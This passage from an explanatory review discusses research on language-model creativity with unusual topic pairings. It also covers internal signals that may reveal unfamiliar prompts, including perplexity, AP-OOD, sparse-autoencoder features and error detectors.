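*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of unusual pairings. It used 100 pairings of an everyday product with a random source of inspiration, such as a backpack with a cactus. Half of the 140 human participants had to describe a property of the source and turn it into a new feature of the product. In one example, toothbrush bristles, which reach tiny spaces, inspired a mattress with fine bristles that brush away dead skin. The other half received only the product and had to identify an unmet need and propose a feature to meet it. Seven models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, did both tasks.

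To keep writing style from influencing the ratings, o3 rewrote all 2,800 ideas as short product descriptions that left out the source and the need. About ten people then rated each idea from 1 to 5 on originality, feasibility, utility and whether it deserved investment.

A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. It gave the models no overall benefit, partly because the models' ideas were already more original than people's when the models started from a need. With a random source, o3's ideas averaged 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 3.76. Llama 3.3 70B's averaged 3.02, which was not reliably higher than people's average.

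The distance between product and source mattered for both people and models. Liu and colleagues measured it by comparing sentences from the Wikipedia articles on the two subjects. For a sneaker and a sofa, both mostly proposed more cushioning. For a car and an octopus, o3 proposed a flexible skin with tiny suction pads so that the car could park itself on a steep wall.

For the models as a group, close pairings led to less original ideas than starting from a need. The disadvantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the closest 20% of pairings. Only o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two highest-rated models, gained from a remote source:

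| Pairings included | Gain in originality for the two models (points out of 5) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Most distant 50% | 0.12 |
| Most distant 10% | 0.24 |

These gains are small, and they could be even smaller in a new experiment, because the researchers chose the two models for their high ratings in this one. Still, the results go against the prediction that more remote pairings produce more generic ideas.

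But topics can be close in meaning and still rarely be paired. Sneakers and sofas are both soft and support the body, yet few texts may discuss them together. The source of an idea can also make it seem original. A rater may find a car with suction pads unexpected because cars seldom have anything to do with octopuses, even if the connection required little invention.

### The cost in feasibility and utility

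Across all the ideas, originality had a strong negative correlation with feasibility (r = −0.74) and a very weak negative correlation with usefulness (r = −0.08). The same pattern held for the models' ideas alone. Overall, raters judged the models' ideas more original and more useful than people's but less feasible.

People and models differed most in the most original tenth of each group's ideas from random sources. These ideas were equally original, but the models' ideas scored 0.81 points higher on utility, 0.60 higher on whether they deserved investment and 0.26 higher on feasibility. One person, given a pickle as the source, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The desk scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for utility.

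Liu and colleagues attribute this to what each group took from the source. People often used its appearance, such as pickle-green paint for a car. Models more often used a mechanism, such as tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches on the car. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 ideas from random sources on this difference, and a second, independent scorer would make the result more convincing. The tendency depends on the prompt. In a preliminary test, models told to respond as an artist attentive to appearances proposed pickle-green cars too.

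This experiment is better evidence that models can combine topics usefully than Skill-Mix, where a text can earn full marks without connecting its parts. A brine capsule uses a real property of pickles to solve a problem that cars have. The sourdough prompt similarly requires the model to apply knowledge of one topic to another, but its explanation must also be accurate, while a product feature only has to be plausible.

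### Connecting unrelated things

None of the models in the product experiment was a flagship of late 2026, but a benchmark called KOMBINE includes some. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, describe it, and the current version of their study covers 35 models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers drew random pairs of well-known things from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and set three tasks:

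- **Association:** connect the two through a chain of true facts. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and his painting *The Starry Night*.
- **Analogy:** find matching relations in both and use them to invent something. A mattress hosts dust mites and a whale hosts barnacles, so Claude Fable 5 turned the vacuum cleaner into a drone that cleans whales.
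- **Blend:** find one description that fits both, then merge them into a new concept. Claude Opus 4.5 combined Adam Smith and bacteria into a "market colony", in which local signals create order without central control.

The researchers also gave the tasks to 75 people. The table shows how often the answers contained a valid connection:

| Task | Average of 35 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
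| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blend | 43.4% | 12.8% |

Three language models judged the answers. On analogies and blends, their unanimous verdicts matched human judgement 75% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Tasks that people skipped counted as failures, which lowers the human scores.

Blends mostly failed when models had to find a description that fit both topics. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous mass of carbohydrate whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. That fits bread, but gas exchange does not make the air spaces in a plant. The model had in effect dropped one topic, although its description appears to cover both. When models found a valid description, they developed it into a coherent concept 97.1% of the time. At least one model solved each pair, so no pair was impossible to blend.

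Flagship models still have difficulty combining unrelated subjects, but these failures don't establish that rarity is the cause, because KOMBINE has no matching set of commonly paired subjects. Blending bread with cheese might be just as hard if the judges required a description that fits both exactly.

The models also produced similar inventions. Schapiro and colleagues compared inventions made from the same pair and counted two as overlapping if they shared at least two nearly identical properties. By this standard, 19.9% of the 2,070 inventions overlapped with another model's. Given opera and documentary film, one model invented a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both use archival footage and take melodies from recorded speech.

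The overlap was much more common for blends (37.3%) than for analogies (2.6%), partly because a blend has to inherit properties from both subjects, which leaves less room for variety. The overall figure also depends on the number of models, because each invention had up to 34 others to overlap with. The rate between any two models was much lower, at 9.3% for models from the same developer and 4.1% for models from different ones. As with the time metaphors, the study does not show how often human inventions would overlap under the same rule.

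### Adding unrelated words to the prompt

An unrelated subject can also increase variety when the model isn't supposed to combine it with anything. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word or sentence in front of requests such as "Name 10 Olympic sports." Each model answered each of 100 requests 100 times, with new random text each time. The table gives the median number of different items across the 100 lists, where 10 would mean the same list every time:

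| Model | Ordinary prompt | Random word added | Random sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |

The increase was large for Gemma, the smallest model, and slight for Nova Pro and Claude. Adding ten random words instead of one did not help further.

This may have nothing to do with what the added words mean. The ordinary prompt was the same all 100 times, while the altered prompt changed each time, and any small change might vary the answers. Agrawal and Goyal also tried meaningless strings of letters with Gemma and report the same figures as for random words, to two decimal places. If that isn't a copying error, random words work no better than random letters.

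More variety can also mean more mistakes. Another set of requests asked for ranked items, such as the ten largest African countries by area. That question has one correct list, so any item outside it is an error. Across all the ranked requests, Gemma's median rose from 22 to 32 with a random word. The researchers noticed no decline in quality, but they did not measure accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five instructions for writing metaphors. One told the model to draw inspiration "from an unexpected domain", which leaves the model to choose the unlikely pairing. Another cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the metaphors more varied by most measures, but the gains were more modest when a language model labelled each metaphor's main idea. Under the strongest instructions, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors the labelling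 model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Much of the added variety may therefore have been in the wording.

### An original idea in stock wording

A model can also use an unusual comparison in a poem that is otherwise clichéd. For example, the poem might compare a salvage reward to the slice of bread a baker owes the neighbour who saved her starter, but still open with "In twilight's hush" and end with a soft golden light.

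A poem about an unusual pairing can contain a new connection and still resemble the model's other poems, because the pairing determines only some of the words. The prompt makes words such as "starter" and "salvage" likely, and the model may find a new connection between them. But many choices would fit for the opening, most of the adjectives and the closing line, and the model tends to pick the ones it uses in other poems.

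Measures of shared wording cannot detect whether a poem's ideas are original. Suppose two poems each have 40 distinct content words and share 12, such as "light", "hush" and "quiet". Their overlap is 12 ÷ 68, or 0.18, which is higher than the average for haiku. Yet one might compare the reward to a slice of bread and the other to a spoonful of starter. Two other poems could have a lower overlap even if both call time a river.

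The poetry study measured only wording, while the product study removed differences in wording before anyone rated the ideas. Their results are therefore compatible, but neither shows how often an original idea and stock wording occur in the same text. To find out, researchers would have to score both ideas and wording in the same outputs.

A model that gives one original answer also won't necessarily give varied answers when asked repeatedly. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave models a test in which they list ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. A user who saw only one answer wouldn't notice the repetition. Neither this test nor three similar ones significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended requests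 would be.

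## Whether a model's own signals show that a prompt is unfamiliar

As it processes a prompt, a language model calculates probabilities and other numbers that the user never sees. These numbers tend to change when the input is unfamiliar, and researchers can read them in open models. But most tests have used typos, unknown names or whole collections of unusual text. A prompt that combines two well-known but rarely paired subjects may contain none of these, so the numbers could easily fail to show that it is unfamiliar.

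### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the actual token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, whose cube root is 0.1, so the perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The model predicted the text about as well as if it had chosen among ten equally likely tokens each time.

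An early study, *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022), found that prompts with lower perplexity tended to work better. The researchers wanted to know why similar prompts gave very different results. When OPT 175B, an open model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic, it was right 40.9% of the time with the question "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time with a question about the most accurate label. The researchers suspected that the better prompts resembled more of the training text. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for this task appeared word for word in that text, so they used perplexity instead of counting how often each prompt appeared.

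They used paraphrasing and translation to expand a few handwritten prompts into 94 to 178 per task. The table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy, where a negative number means that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy:

| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
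| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |

The pattern was strong for some tasks and absent for others. Gonen and colleagues limit their claim to reasonable prompts for a given task. They compared different wordings of the same request, so their results don't show that models do worse on requests about unfamiliar subjects.

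Perplexity can also fail to reveal a rare combination written in ordinary sentences, because it averages over every token. Suppose a prompt about salvage law has 20 tokens. Nineteen have a probability of 0.2, and the last names the reader's job. The perplexity is 5.8 if the job is "captain", with a probability of 0.01, and 7.3 if it is "baker", with a probability of 0.0001. Slightly unusual phrasing could raise the perplexity by as much as this hundredfold drop in the job's probability. If the prompt had 100 tokens, 99 of them with a probability of 0.2, the two values would be 5.2 and 5.4.

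A more targeted measure would be the ratio of the probability of "baker" with the mention of salvage law to its probability without it. The logarithm of that ratio is the model's estimate of the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "baker" and the mention of salvage law. Someone would still have to choose which words represent each topic.

### Comparing a prompt with known inputs

Other detectors use a model's internal representation of the text. For each token, the model calculates a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the token and its context. A detector can measure how far a new text's embeddings are from those of known inputs.

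One common method for detecting unfamiliar text starts by averaging the text's embeddings. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) show how this can hide what is unusual. Suppose every known text has two tokens, with embeddings of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a new text has embeddings of (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so the method cannot tell them apart.

AP-OOD, short for attention pooling for out-of-distribution detection, uses weighted averages instead. It learns a set of directions from the known inputs, then does the following for each direction:

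1. Give more weight to tokens whose embeddings point further in that direction.
2. Average the text's embeddings with these weights, and record how far the result lies along the direction.
3. Do the same for the embeddings of all the known inputs together.
4. Square the difference between the two results.

The detector adds up the squared differences for all the directions and marks a text as unfamiliar if the total is large. In the example, the known tokens lie at 2 and −2 along the direction (1, 1). The token at 2 gets about 98% of the weight, so the weighted average is about 1.9. The new text's tokens both lie at 0, so its average is 0 and the squared difference is about 3.7, whereas it would be zero for a known text.

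Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They set each detector to accept 95% of known inputs and measured how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepted, so lower is better:

| Task | Known inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AP-OOD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | BBC articles | Other news, Reddit posts, casual dialogues | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| English–French translation | A standard translation dataset | Software, legal and medical text, the Koran, subtitles, other news | 70.4% | 77.1% |
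| Audio classification | Sounds of seven machines | Sounds of eight other machines | 22.4% | 36.4% |

AP-OOD was the best method on average for every task, but it still missed most of the unfamiliar text in translation.

The best alternative for translation was perplexity, here calculated on the model's output instead of the prompt. For summaries, perplexity was much worse and missed 63% of the unfamiliar inputs. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few good translations, while an article has many good summaries. A low probability may then mean only that the model chose one good summary among many. An explanation of salvage law for a baker is more like a summary, because it can also be written well in many ways.

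These tests don't show whether AP-OOD could detect a rare pairing. Each unfamiliar set came from a different collection of text than the familiar set, so the two could differ in vocabulary, format and subject at once. The main tests also used models trained for a single task, and Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

### What typos change inside a model

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features". Features are useful because each ideally matches one concept, such as bread or ships, whereas a single internal number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B turns the 4,096 numbers for each token into 65,536 features, most of them zero, and uses those to rebuild the original numbers. Its training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt numbers and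 the total activity of the features.

Suresh and colleagues used autoencoders to study their small model trained on stories without typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. To make typos, they swapped neighbouring letters, replaced letters with ones from nearby keys or changed capitals. The number of active features in the sixth layer rose almost linearly with the share of words that had typos, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had one. Llama 3.1 8B also activated more features on test questions with typos, and its accuracy fell.

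They then combined two signs of unfamiliar input into an energy score:

energy = (reconstruction error ÷ typical error) + Σ zᵢ × log[(1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ]

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which it was active. Rare features raise the score most, because a feature active on 1% of the examples has a weight of log 99, or 4.6, while one active on half of them has a weight of zero.

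For the small model, the average energy rose from 527.9 for clean stories to 568.7 when half the words in the same stories had typos. For Llama, it rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos. But the scores of clean and altered texts overlapped, especially when fewer words had typos, so individual texts are harder to tell apart than the averages.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar input pushes a model's activity away from the patterns it learned and leads it to infer spurious concepts. The evidence for the change in activity is good. The claim about spurious concepts is less certain, because the small model's autoencoder was also trained only on clean stories. Some of the extra features may appear because the autoencoder represents unfamiliar activity poorly, not because the model was using those concepts.

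Another experiment tested whether changing these features improves answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to bring its features for error-filled speech transcripts closer to those for the clean text. Its accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. Accuracy on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain probably had little to do with unfamiliar input.

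The energy score can also miss rare pairings, because each pᵢ measures how often one feature is active, regardless of which others are active with it. If a prompt activates a common feature for law and a common one for baking, the formula adds no penalty for the combination. Only the reconstruction error could show that the pairing is unusual. A simple count of features has a different problem, because it might rise for any prompt with two subjects, even a common pair such as wine and cheese.

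Different measures may not agree on which texts are unfamiliar. Among texts with typos in 20% of the words, the energy score had almost no correlation with two established measures (absolute value below 0.09).

Suresh and colleagues had no access to the internal activity of OpenAI's models, so they could test only the models' answers. Outside researchers have the same problem with any flagship model of late 2026 that is available only as a commercial service.

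### Features for known and unknown names

Some features indicate whether a model recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found them in Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then looked for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

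The best features worked for all four types of name. One was active on real names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on made-up names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features also affected the replies. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

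The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by making later layers attend less to the name, so they retrieve fewer facts about it. The researchers found both features with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model. Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" may therefore build on a signal that pretraining already produced.

Gemma's own statements were less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

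"Turquoise Submarine" shows that the "unknown" feature can respond to a strange combination of ordinary words, at least within a name. But Ferrando and colleagues tested single names, not pairs of subjects. If a model recognizes both salvage law and sourdough, the "known" feature could be active on each without indicating that the pairing is rare.

### Unfamiliar prompts and bad answers

A detector of unfamiliar prompts does not necessarily predict bad answers. GPT-5-thinking-nano answered most test questions correctly even when they contained a few typos, so predicting a wrong answer to every such prompt would usually be a mistake. A detector could also miss wrong answers about familiar subjects, such as GPT-4o's answer about the dead cat in Schrödinger's box.

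Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that predict errors. They left out questions the model declined and compared its activity just before right and wrong answers. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature had an AUROC of 73.2%. This means that the feature correctly ranks a random pair of one right and one wrong answer 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

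*HalluSAE* (2026) also uses autoencoder features to detect false answers, and links some of them to particular errors, such as altered numbers and confused entities. Such features could be useful even if they never respond to an unusual pairing. Conversely, a signal could correctly mark the sourdough prompt as unfamiliar even if the model then writes a good explanation.

### Tests on pairs of conditions

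Hofmann's, Suresh's and Ferrando's teams did not test their signals on rare pairings of topics. The closest test comes from the 2024 paper on knowledge overshadowing by Zhang and colleagues, who tried to predict errors by removing one token at a time to see whether the model was ignoring it. CoDA later did much the same by masking words. Zhang's method detects when a model neglects a condition in the prompt, whether or not the pairing is unfamiliar.

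The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors it catches, ranged from about 42% to 84%. Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because the errors were so common. On a test called Celebrity, Llama 2 7B made this kind of error 82.7% of the time, and the detector scored 73.8%. If both figures cover the same prompts, a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 91%. The method did better than a constant alarm in some settings where errors were less common.

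In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared a newer version of the detector with asking Llama 2 and Mistral 7B whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give. The detector predicted errors with 18% to 53% accuracy, while asking the models predicted them with at most 5.3% accuracy. These models date from 2023, so newer ones may be better at judging their own answers.

To test whether any signal S responds to rare topic pairings, researchers could use four prompts, which ask for salvage law or food hygiene rules to be explained to a captain or a baker. They would then calculate

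S(salvage, baker) + S(hygiene, captain) − S(salvage, captain) − S(hygiene, baker)

Each subject and each reader appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result will be zero if the signal is only the sum of how unusual each part is. If the result is consistently above zero across many such sets, the signal depends on the pairing itself. Researchers could also grade the four explanations to find out whether a higher signal predicts a worse explanation.
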